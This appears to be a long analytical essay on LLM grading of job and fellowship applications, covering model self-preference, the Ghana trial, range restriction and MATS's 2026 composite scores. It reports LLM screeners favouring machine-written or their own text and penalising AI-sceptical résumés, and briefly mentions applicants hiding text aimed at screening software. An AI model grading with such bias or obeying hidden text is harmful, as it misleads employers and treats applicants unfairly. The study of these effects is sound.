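Many applicants now use an LLM to write or polish their applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested how this affects an LLM screener. They took 2,245 résumés from before LLMs were common and had models write new versions of the opening summaries. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same person.

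After adjusting for measurable features such as length and tone, the larger models' bias was 67% to 82%. This is a difference between two probabilities, so the models chose their own version about 84% to 91% of the time. Some of this preference could be justified if their summaries were clearer in ways the adjustment missed. But the three models that Xu and colleagues compared with human judges tended to choose their own summary even when people thought the human one was better.

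A language model's preference seems to be more for machine-written prose in general than for its own work. GPT-4o, for example, chose summaries by DeepSeek-V3 over its own. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants with a summary written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with a human-written one.

Telling the screener not to consider who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. A majority vote with two very small models reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. But very small models may be poor judges of quality, and the result doesn't show whether the panel still picked the better summaries.

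Newer models' scores still depend on which model wrote the text. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for the same 500 pairings of a candidate and a job. Nine of those models then gave 414,000 scores from 1 to 10. When the graders were given only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. An applicant's choice of writing tool could therefore change the score by almost a full point. By comparison, when given only the CVs, the graders scored strong candidates 2.25 points above moderate ones.

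Showing the CV with the letter reduced the largest advantage from 0.45 to 0.12 points. Even then, with the worst combination of writing tools, about two of every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of the tool alone. The charity sees only a statement, so the larger effects are the relevant ones. Asking for a CV as well would probably make its scores depend less on the applicant's chatbot.

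A cover letter tailored to a particular job used to be evidence of motivation because it took effort to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became more closely tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. An LLM grader instructed to reward tailoring would keep doing so even after tailoring had become weak evidence of motivation.

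Using AI to write an essay may raise its scores for style more than its scores for substance. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used an LLM to score the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that a detection tool classed as mainly AI-written. Scores for grammar, style and clarity rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. Scores for leadership and commitment to public service rose less, and they had begun to rise before the release, so AI may not have caused the increase.

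That is only partly reassuring, because the leadership score depended on whether applicants named a future role and gave details of how they would reach it, and a chatbot can supply such a plan on request. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* similarly argues that machine-written exam essays earn high marks because rubrics describe properties that generative models can reliably optimise.

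Human raters may err in the other direction. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers rated essays lower when they suspected AI had written them, even after adjusting for essay quality. If the charity's staff do the same, correcting the grader against their scores will carry the effect of their suspicions into its scores.

Polished wording can raise the agency score because readers infer agency partly from verbs. A chatbot can turn "I helped with the rota" into "I spearheaded an overhaul of the rota" without the applicant having done anything more. The charity could test this by having a chatbot polish ten old statements, checking that it added no facts, and scoring both versions. If the agency scores rise, they partly measure wording. Some applicants also hide text meant only for the screening software, which shouldn't change any score either.

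### When good writing is part of the attribute

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that two models marked essays down severely for informal language and non-native phrasing, but not answers in mathematics. Whether such a penalty is an error depends on what the score should measure. It may be fair when rating a copy-editor, but a score for competence at building software should not fall because of non-native phrasing.

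Other cues raise the same difficulty. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance (2026)* found that most models ranked résumés expressing scepticism about AI below otherwise identical ones, although the sceptical versions were professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight. An employer might consider enthusiasm for AI relevant to some jobs, but caution could be just as valuable in others. In Malt's experiment, Gemini lowered freelancers' scores for charging less than the client offered, apparently because it treated a low price as a sign of inexperience. Price is relevant to hiring, but it is weak evidence of competence.

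The fellowship falls somewhere in between. Fellows have to leave instructions that volunteers can follow, so the charity could reasonably count clear explanation as part of competence and ignore grammatical slips that don't obscure the meaning. It should decide this before running the test, because once it has seen that non-native phrasing lowers an applicant's score by a point, it can easily persuade itself that fluency mattered all along.

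## Whether the score predicts how people turn out

Even if a competence score changes when, and only when, something relevant in a statement changes, it may be little help in choosing fellows, because what people write about themselves may have little to do with how they work. To get predictive evidence, the charity keeps the scores and later checks whether people with higher scores did better on a criterion, such as whether their software is still in use a year after the fellowship.

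It takes time to see how people turn out, so researchers often use a criterion they can measure sooner. The quickest is the next selector's opinion, such as an interviewer's rating a few weeks later. If the scores correlate with that rating, they predict the interviewer's opinion, and the interviewer may be as easily swayed by fluent talk as the grader is by fluent prose. An interviewer who has seen the score may also just be agreeing with it.

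A job offer looks more like success, but it also depends on the number of places, the pass mark and who turns up for the interview. Only later measures of performance, such as a supervisor's rating, a person's output or how long they stay, come from the work itself. Even these contain error, because supervisors make mistakes too.

### The people whose outcomes are missing

A charity that waits a year will still see outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. Suppose eight applicants each got a different score, and someone knew how well each would do in the fellowship, on a scale from 1 to 10.

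| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Across all eight people, score and performance correlate at 0.63. If the charity accepts only those who score 7 or more, it gets performance records only for the last four, whose correlation is 0.18. The score would look nearly useless, even though the people the charity accepted averaged 6 in performance and those it rejected would have averaged 4.

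This weakening is called range restriction. Selection removes most of the differences in score, while everything else that affects performance varies as much as before. In a large group, if *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among those selected, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, then

correlation among those selected = *r* · *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² · *u*²)

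If the full correlation is 0.5 and the scores of the people the charity accepted have half the original spread, it would find a correlation of about 0.28 among them. It can run the formula backwards to estimate the full correlation if it kept the scores of the people it rejected.

The formula can't identify individual mistakes, so the charity will never find out that the applicant with a 6 would have done as well as the one with a 9. It could accept a few people at random from below the cut-off, but that would use up places. To avoid this, it could score everyone for one round, choose fellows by the old method without showing the selectors the scores, and compare the scores with the results a year later. The old method still narrows the range of scores, but usually by much less than selecting on the score itself.

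### A randomised trial in Ghana

Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, tested an LLM grader in a real selection round with a Ghanaian non-profit that places graduates in disadvantaged rural schools for two years. In 2023, 697 eligible applicants answered six essay questions, and their answers averaged about 370 words each. Four questions were about fit with the organisation, one was about grit and one was about leadership. Each answer received 1 to 5 points under a written rubric, and applicants with a total of 18 or more were invited to an assessment day.

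The LLM was a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Its prompt contained the rubric, expanded with further features of good answers, but no scored examples. Both GPT-4 and human graders, who were employees or former fellows, graded every application. The grade that counted was then chosen at random. It was the human grader's for 194 applicants, GPT-4's for 175, and the grade a human settled on after seeing GPT-4's for 328. Different people assessed the applicants on the day, without knowing which type of grade had counted for each one.

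| | Human graders | Human graders shown GPT-4's grade | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Average total, out of 30 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| Invited to the assessment day | 115 (59%) | 217 (66%) | 162 (93%) |
| Attended | 55 (28%) | 108 (33%) | 84 (48%) |
| Received an offer | 40 (21%) | 83 (25%) | 68 (39%) |
| Accepted it | 29 (15%) | 54 (16%) | 46 (26%) |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Awuah and colleagues found that using GPT-4 alone raised the share of applicants who received an offer by 84% and the share hired by 73%. Showing GPT-4's grade to human graders had no statistically significant effect on either.

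### More invitations or better choices

The third row of the table affects how to interpret the last two. GPT-4 gave 3.7 points per answer and the human graders gave 3.0, a difference of about four points over six answers. Because the cut-off stayed at 18, GPT-4 rejected only 13 of its 175 applicants, while the human graders rejected 79 of 194. The headline result therefore compares human selection with inviting almost everyone.

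The non-profit offered a place to everyone who averaged at least 50 out of 100 on the day, and left places empty if too few people did. Under that rule, more invitations would almost certainly have led to more offers even if GPT-4 had assigned its generous grades at random. A non-profit with a fixed number of places to fill would mostly have just interviewed more people.

Of the 115 people whom the human graders invited, 35% ended up with an offer. At that rate, GPT-4's 162 invitations would have led to about 56 offers, but they led to 68. By this rough calculation, GPT-4's leniency explains more than half of the increase in offers. The rest comes from the higher share of its invitations that led to an offer, 42% compared with 35%, and that difference is small enough to be chance. Leniency would explain less of the increase if the people whom the human graders turned away were weaker than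 those they invited.

A different model could have changed the trial's main result considerably. Awuah and colleagues had other LLMs grade the same answers, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an average of 3.07, close to the human graders' average. With the cut-off at 18, it would have invited far fewer people than GPT-4 did. If GPT-4's totals roughly followed a bell curve, raising its cut-off to 22 would have matched the human graders' invitation rate and made the trial a much better test of who chose well.

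Awuah and colleagues saw the problem and also compared equal numbers of top-ranked applicants from each route.

| Applicants compared | Received an offer, human graders | Received an offer, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 32% | 49% |
| Top 30 | 31% | 57% |
| Top 10 | 33% | 71% |

Leniency can't explain these gaps, so they are much better evidence of discrimination than the 73%. The trial's registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), specified a similar comparison between the same number of top candidates from each route, but using their scores on the assessment day. Counting offers instead treats everyone who didn't attend as a failure, and about half of those invited didn't attend, often because the non-profit set the dates at short notice. The estimates are also rough. The gap for the top 50 could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points, and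 so many applicants tied that the three routes' "top 10" groups contained 63 people.

The paper's other argument rests on correlations with grades on the assessment day, which were 0.35 for GPT-4's totals and 0.07 for the human graders' totals. But the two correlations come from separate selection routes. The human graders' figure covers only people who had passed their cut-off, while GPT-4 let nearly everyone through, so range restriction lowers the human graders' correlation much more than GPT-4's.

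A fairer comparison uses both sets of grades for all 247 people who attended. An extra point from GPT-4 was associated with 0.78 more points on the day, and an extra point from a human grader with 0.36 more. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.36), so it can't support the paper's conclusion that GPT-4's grades were more informative.

These results suggest that GPT-4 ranked applicants at least as well as one human grader did, and perhaps better. One likely reason is that its grades were more consistent. Two human graders gave the same answer the same grade only 44% of the time, whereas GPT-4 repeated its own grade about 79% of the time. The trial also shows that the non-profit's cut-off had been excluding many people who could have passed the assessment day. The non-profit could have fixed that without an LLM by lowering the cut-off.

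### Why human graders overrode GPT-4

In the assisted route, the graders entered a grade, saw GPT-4's and could then change their own. When their initial grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed from it in 81% of cases. Graders took 13% to 17% longer per answer than without GPT-4's help.

Awuah and colleagues connect this to algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement. But the graders revised their grade 62% of the time when GPT-4's was lower and 23% of the time when it was higher. That difference is better explained by graders having noticed that GPT-4 was too generous than by simple distrust of the machine.

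The human graders may also have distrusted the essays. A detection tool classed at least one answer as machine-written in 60% of applications, and every answer in 32%. It flagged none of the previous year's essays, which applicants had written before ChatGPT existed. Both GPT-4 and the human graders gave flagged answers higher grades, but the difference in the human graders' grades shrank as the round went on, and they overrode GPT-4 more often on these answers.

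The assessment day results gave little support to their suspicion. In the human route, 20% of people with wholly machine-written applications got an offer, compared with 21% of the others. In the GPT-4 route, the figures were about 43% and 37%. Each route had only about 60 wholly machine-written applications, so a modest disadvantage could still exist.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing in which giving applicants and founders access to ChatGPT lowered evaluators' accuracy by an estimated 4% to 9%. A score that predicted performance when people wrote their own statements may therefore predict it less well now.

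People can also follow a machine's advice too readily, as Norton (2026) describes in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The graders in Ghana had to commit to their own grade first, which may have made them less willing to follow GPT-4. How much a human check adds probably depends on details like this.

### From the assessment day to the job

The criterion in Ghana was performance on a single day, which included a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. "Hiring success" in the paper means an accepted offer. The trial didn't follow the new teachers into the classroom, so it offers no evidence on how much their pupils learned or whether they stayed for two years. The GPT-4 of March 2023 is several generations old, and newer models may rank applicants better.

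In a larger experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Interviews by the voice agent led to 12% more job offers. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every decision, so the result is evidence about how well an AI can ask questions, not how well it can score applicants.

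In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had behaved at work, and an LLM rated their personality from the typed answers. Adding these ratings to a personality questionnaire predicted helpful behaviour at work better than the questionnaire alone. However, the participants reported that behaviour themselves in the same study, and no employer confirmed it. Someone who likes to present herself as helpful will do so in both the interview and the self-report.

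Couvillion's dissertation comparing prompted LLMs with trained scoring models also found that the LLMs' competency scores improved predictions of outcomes more than the trained models' scores did. There is much more evidence from supervisors and employers' records for trained models. Liff and colleagues compared HireVue's interview scores with performance measures from five organisations and found an average correlation of 0.24. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study from Amazon, a trained model scored spoken answers in a job simulation, and its scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at between 0.08 and 0.21.

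In both studies, the same kind of scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 to 0.74. A charity whose LLM grader agrees this closely with its staff should therefore not expect the grader to predict performance nearly as well.

### Structured interviews and work samples

Whether 0.24 is a good result depends on the alternatives. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. The last column below converts its averages into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants turns out to be the better performer, which would be 50% if scores predicted nothing. The conversion assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves.

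| Method | Average correlation with job performance | One setting in ten falls below | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for all) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Work sample (a piece of the actual job) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |

Structured interviews predict best on average, but their predictions are far from certain, and their accuracy varies a great deal between workplaces. Where they are weaker, they predict no better than unstructured interviews do on average.

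These correlations are not directly comparable with the ones for trained models, because Sackett and colleagues adjusted theirs for error in the performance measures and, where they had good grounds, for range restriction. If the performance measures in the HireVue study had a reliability of 0.60, for example, correcting for that alone would raise the study's correlation from 0.24 to about 0.31, which is close to the figure for work samples. However, most of the study's authors worked for the vendor.

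Corrections can also overstate a method's validity. Earlier summaries corrected studies of current employees for the large range restriction found in studies of job applicants, although restriction among current employees is usually slight. About 80% of the studies were of current employees. When Sackett and colleagues removed this correction and added newer data, the estimated validity of work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and that of unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19.

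The change also affects claims about AI. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, concludes that trained models predict performance about as well as tests of mental ability do. He puts the correlation at 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. Sackett and colleagues' latest estimate for those tests is 0.23. If the two do predict about equally well, the trained models' corrected figure is probably well below 0.40 too.

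In the same research, assessment centres, which combine several exercises much as the non-profit's assessment day did, correlate with job performance at about 0.33. If GPT-4's grades in Ghana predicted how well applicants teach only through what the assessment day measured, their correlation with teaching performance would be roughly 0.35 × 0.33, or 0.12. The higher scorer of two applicants would then be the better teacher about 54% of the time. The true figure could be higher, since essays may reveal something that one day of exercises does not.

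Sackett and colleagues also found that methods tied to a particular job tend to predict better than measures of general qualities. This is a reason to ask the fellowship applicant to repair a small scheduling program and write instructions for volunteers, rather than infer her competence from 300 words about a rota. An LLM could help to grade that task, but it would then be assessing a piece of the actual work.

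Whichever method it chooses, the charity will struggle to test it alone. If a score's true correlation with performance is 0.3, the charity needs data on about 85 fellows for an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. At ten fellows a year, this would take more than eight years, and the model will have been replaced long before then. Several charities could collect the same amount of evidence in a year or two if they agreed on one prompt, one model version and one measure of success.

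## Folding several ratings into one number

Testing specialists use the term "composite" for a number calculated from several ratings by a fixed formula, such as an average. The fellowship applicant's ratings of 7 for competence, 8 for agency and 6 for fit average 7. Another applicant, H, with ratings of 2, 10 and 9 would also average 7. The two would tie in a spreadsheet sorted by the average, although H's competence rating of 2 may mean that H can't build anything.

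The argument for using a composite is that the charity has to choose ten of its forty applicants, and three columns of scores don't show who comes first when different applicants lead in different columns. People are inconsistent when they weigh several ratings in their heads, and a fixed formula does better. On this argument, the charity should choose a formula, calculate everyone's composite and accept the top ten.

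Decades of research support the claim about formulas. But the charity doesn't need a full ranking, and a formula that outperforms an impression can still be a poor way to decide.

### How much of an order a decision needs

The charity has to find the ten strongest applicants to fill its places, but it doesn't need to rank the rest. It can compare some applicants without a formula. If one applicant scores at least as high as another on every attribute and higher on at least one, she ranks above the other whatever positive weights the charity chooses.

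The formula matters when each of two applicants scores higher than the other on at least one rating. If the three ratings were unrelated, one of two random applicants would score higher on all three only a quarter of the time. If they all correlated at 0.75, as the LLM's competence and agency scores did in the invented matrix, this would happen about two thirds of the time. In the remaining pairs, the order depends on the weights the charity picks.

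### Formulas against impressions

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing statistical formulas with experts' impressions and found that the formulas predicted outcomes better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a formula doesn't need good weights to do this. At the University of Oregon, teachers had rated 111 psychology graduate students a few years after admission. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college correlated at 0.48 with those ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements.

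The 0.19 is weak evidence on its own because it comes from only 23 students. The committee had also selected these students by its own judgement, so range restriction probably lowered the committee's figure more than the formula's.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the same idea on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven attributes, including judgement and motivation, and then given an overall rating. The table shows how different ways of combining the seven ratings correlated with supervisors' later ratings of performance. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 attempts, and the weights were always positive.

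| | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist's overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, the psychologists predicted about as well as someone who weighted the seven ratings at random, with new weights for each candidate. Using the same random weights for every candidate roughly doubled the correlation. The psychologists may also have known more about the candidates than the ratings contained. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to rate and at rating it, but bad at combining the ratings.

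Summaries of many studies agree that formulas predict outcomes better than expert judgement does. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples. Formulas correlated with job performance at 0.44 on average and expert judgement at 0.28. At those levels, the person with the higher score in a pair would be the better performer about 65% of the time with a formula and 59% with a judge. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for expert judgement. Under the strictest correction for the accuracy formulas lose when their weights are fitted to one group and used on another, their advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

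*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered studies of health and behaviour more broadly. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In many of the others, a formula made little difference.

These studies compared formulas with people. An LLM that gives one overall score might weight attributes more consistently than a person, but nobody chose its weights. In the experiment on Malt by Hoffmann and colleagues, Gemini took off more than three times as many points for too little experience as for unsuitable skills, but a client might want skills to count for more than experience. With separate ratings and a written formula, the charity can at least see the weights and change them.

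RAND's result in favour of a single rubric doesn't contradict this, because it concerned matching experts' overall marks, not predicting outcomes.

### Choosing the weights

The exact weights matter less than people tend to expect. Dawes points out that if two ratings are unrelated, a composite that counts the first twice correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second twice. If the ratings correlate at 0.75, the two composites correlate at 0.97. Most applicants would keep roughly the same place, although someone near the cut-off could gain or lose a fellowship.

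Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for a small organisation. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 people for each attribute, all with known outcomes, before they beat equal ones. For three attributes, the charity would need 45 to 60 past fellows.

As with a panel of models, the charity first has to divide each score by its column's standard deviation so that the ratings have the same spread. Otherwise the attribute with the widest spread counts most.

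Choosing weights also means deciding what matters. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet and opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and injured them less, and the city adopted it.

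The charity's trustees could likewise set the weights and have the grader supply only the ratings. In Denver, one bullet beat the old one on every count, but near a cut-off one applicant is rarely better than another on every rating. Fitting the weights to data still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide whether success means a good supervisor's report or software that volunteers still use a year later.

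### What a formula cannot repair

A composite contains only what its ratings contain. If fluent prose raises all three of the LLM's scores, it raises their average too.

This limits how far Dawes's reply to an ethical objection applies to LLM ratings. Dawes had overheard a woman complain that a university had rejected her based on mere numbers, without an interview. He answered that an interview wouldn't have shown what she was like either, and that her grades represented three and a half years of work. He added that admitting a low scorer for a special talent means turning away a higher scorer who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. His point about exceptions also applies to the charity, but his point about grades doesn't, because an LLM's rating of 300 words is much weaker evidence than a university record.

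A formula also ignores any fact that isn't one of its inputs, such as a reference saying that an applicant invented her last job. Meehl called such rare but decisive facts "broken-leg" cues. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot them, but argue that people think they see them too often and lose more accuracy than they gain. The charity could list a few disqualifying facts in advance and let staff override the formula only for those.

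A sum also lets strengths make up for any deficiency, as H's average of 7 shows. Setting a minimum for each attribute prevents this, but every extra minimum adds another chance of rejecting someone by mistake. Suppose an applicant's long-run average is one point above the minimum on all three attributes. With the standard error of 0.66 from the earlier example, she has about a 6% chance of falling short on each attribute and, if the errors are independent, about an 18% chance of falling short on at least one.

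If the errors in the three ratings are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.66 ÷ √3, or about 0.38, compared with 0.66 for a single rating. But if the LLM returns all three scores in one reply, one generous reading can raise them together, and the standard error of the average stays closer to 0.66. A charity that sees 7.00 beside one name and 6.67 beside another will probably treat the first person as better, although the gap is smaller than the standard error in both cases.

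### The MATS selection of 2026

MATS, the fellowship for AI safety researchers, used an LLM-graded composite score to choose among applicants for summer 2026. It described the results in 31 working analyses dated 10 May 2026. Some of the written conclusions don't match the tables, so the figures below come from the tables.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed a first LLM screen. An LLM then graded their materials against rubrics. For the empirical research track, which 1,683 people had chosen, MATS combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 4:

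composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a composite of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). About 600 people with the highest composites went on to the final stage, as did some others by special routes. Finalists applied to particular research groups, and each group ranked the applicants it wanted. Across all tracks, the groups ranked 189 people, and 126 received offers.

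An applicant with 4 for research skills and 2 each for engineering and soft skills gets 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.0. An applicant with 2 for research skills and 4 each for the other two gets 1.0 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. An outstanding researcher with modest engineering and soft skills therefore gets the same score as a modest researcher who is outstanding at both.

MATS also multiplied the research rating by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how relevant the applicant's experience was. The main formula tied the two applicants, but if both had only distantly relevant experience, this adjustment would lower the first to 2.2 and the second to 2.6.

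MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures how well the composite predicted the groups' choices with a figure called AUC. Take one random applicant whom some group ranked and one whom no group ranked. The AUC is the chance that the ranked applicant has the higher composite, and guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.82 in the whole pool of 1,683 and 0.68 among 791 finalists. (*How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts only 638 finalists on this track, apparently because it defines the stage differently.)

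The AUC of 0.82 is high mainly because MATS had used the composite to decide whom the groups would see. Of the 1,536 people whom no group ranked, 892 never reached the final stage. The two AUCs imply that ranked applicants had the higher composite in about 93% of comparisons with those 892, which the selection largely guaranteed. The AUC of 0.68 avoids this problem, although range restriction probably makes it too low for applicants in general. It also measures agreement with the groups' opinions, since nobody yet knew how the fellows would perform.

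#### Whether the formula suited the groups

MATS chose its weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with equal weights and with weights fitted to the groups' choices, using the 480 finalists who had all five ratings.

| Weights | Research | Machine learning | Software | Maths | Soft skills | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's own | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.674 |
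| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.675 |
| Fitted | 0.57 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.710 |

Equal weights did as well as MATS's own, as Dawes would have predicted. The fitted weights did slightly better, but MATS seems to have fitted and tested them on the same people, which inflates their measured performance. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.709 when predicting from the five separate ratings, against 0.662 for the composite. The gain of 0.046 could be anything from about −0.01 to 0.11, so the composite may have lost a little information or none.

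A single set of weights may hide disagreement between groups. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each rating was associated with being chosen in three research areas. A positive number means groups were more likely to rank people who had a higher rating.

| Research area | Research | Machine learning | Software | Maths | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How models work internally | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
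| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight of AI | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The groups in each area ranked only 41 to 60 people, and MATS gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The difference for maths is harder to attribute to chance. Maths had only 7% of the weight in the composite, yet it was the best predictor of who was chosen to study how models work internally.

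MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* is weaker evidence of disagreement. For each of 25 groups, it correlates the composite with the group's ranking of the applicants it chose. The correlations range from −0.60 to 0.88, and MATS concludes that groups differ substantially. But each group ranked only 5 to 24 people, and with lists that short, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.41, close to the actual figure of about 0.42. The average correlation, 0.15, is more informative, because it means the composite was a poor guide to which of its chosen applicants a group liked best.

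#### A work test and the LLM's advice

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some finalists a five-hour research engineering test that they had designed independently of MATS's rubrics. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the test score among the 87 people who completed the test. The true figure for this group could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26.

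Range restriction probably lowered this figure, since all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. If their composites had half the original spread, the upper end of that range would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the full pool. The test also covered only engineering, while half the composite was research skills. But even the software engineering rating correlated with the test at only 0.15. This is a reason for concern about the composite, but far from proof that it fails.

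The first LLM screen had also given the groups recommendations about individual applicants. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* counts pairs of one finalist and one group that person applied to.

| LLM's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |

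The rates are low partly because each group could take only a few people. They rise in the right order, but the groups saw the advice before ranking anyone, which may explain some of the agreement. The LLM's rejections were better than random, since they included 6 ranked pairs instead of about 23. MATS calls them highly accurate, but groups ranked only 2.8% of all pairs, so even random rejections would have been "right" 97% of the time.

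None of these figures cover applicants whom MATS had screened out earlier, because no group could rank them. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers some applicants who reached the final stage by other routes. MATS admitted 14 people to that stage for their results on a coding test, and groups ranked five of them. It admitted another 118 mainly because of the LLM's advice about particular groups, and groups ranked 13. Groups were therefore interested in some people whom the composite alone would have excluded, but it is unknown how many of the 892 others would have interested them.

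Mentors' own ratings offer some support for a single number. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyses how mentors in four earlier rounds rated their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. One underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variance, equivalent to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the ratings. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, but real overlap between the qualities would produce the same pattern. Either way, averaging the four ratings loses little. A second factor accounted for another 21% to 23%, so the mentors made some further distinction.

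### Alternatives to a single ranking

A profile shows the separate ratings without adding them up. It takes no extra work to produce, and H's 2 for competence stays visible. But staff then have to combine the numbers themselves, which brings back the inconsistency that formulas avoid. If the LLM's scores mostly reflect one impression, a profile also makes them look more informative than they are.

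MATS is considering a separate advisory composite score for each research area. This would keep the formula fixed within each area while letting groups value different things, but it would require several sets of weights, with fewer people to test each set on.

Reporting the composite as an interval shows its error. If the errors are independent, the fellowship applicant's composite would appear as 6.2 to 7.8 instead of 7.0. To estimate the interval, the charity has to pay for repeated runs, ideally with several models and prompts, and it still has to choose between people whose intervals overlap.

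The charity could also use the standard error to group applicants into bands. With a standard error of 0.38, two composites have to differ by about one point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the charity could treat everyone within a band one point wide as tied. If composites follow a bell curve and the three ratings overlap as much as competence and agency did, about eleven of the forty applicants would fall in a band centred on the cut-off. The charity would accept those above the band, reject those below it and decide about the eleven with a work test, a closer reading or a lottery. The drawbacks are the extra assessment and the arbitrary edges of the band, since someone just below it may be no worse than someone just inside.

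MATS's results show why broad bands are safer than fine ones. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 finalists into tenths by composite. From the lowest tenth upwards, groups ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38% of them. The fall from 30% to 2% is too large to be chance, and may have something to do with the special routes into the final stage. In broader bands the pattern is clear:

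| Position among finalists | People | Ranked by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | 235 | 33 (14%) |
| Next 30% | 167 | 39 (23%) |
| Highest 30% | 173 | 58 (34%) |

A cut-off at the 30th to 40th percentile would have excluded 32 or 33 of the 130 people whom groups ranked, or about a quarter. MATS nevertheless concludes from the same data that such a cut-off would exclude nobody with a real chance.

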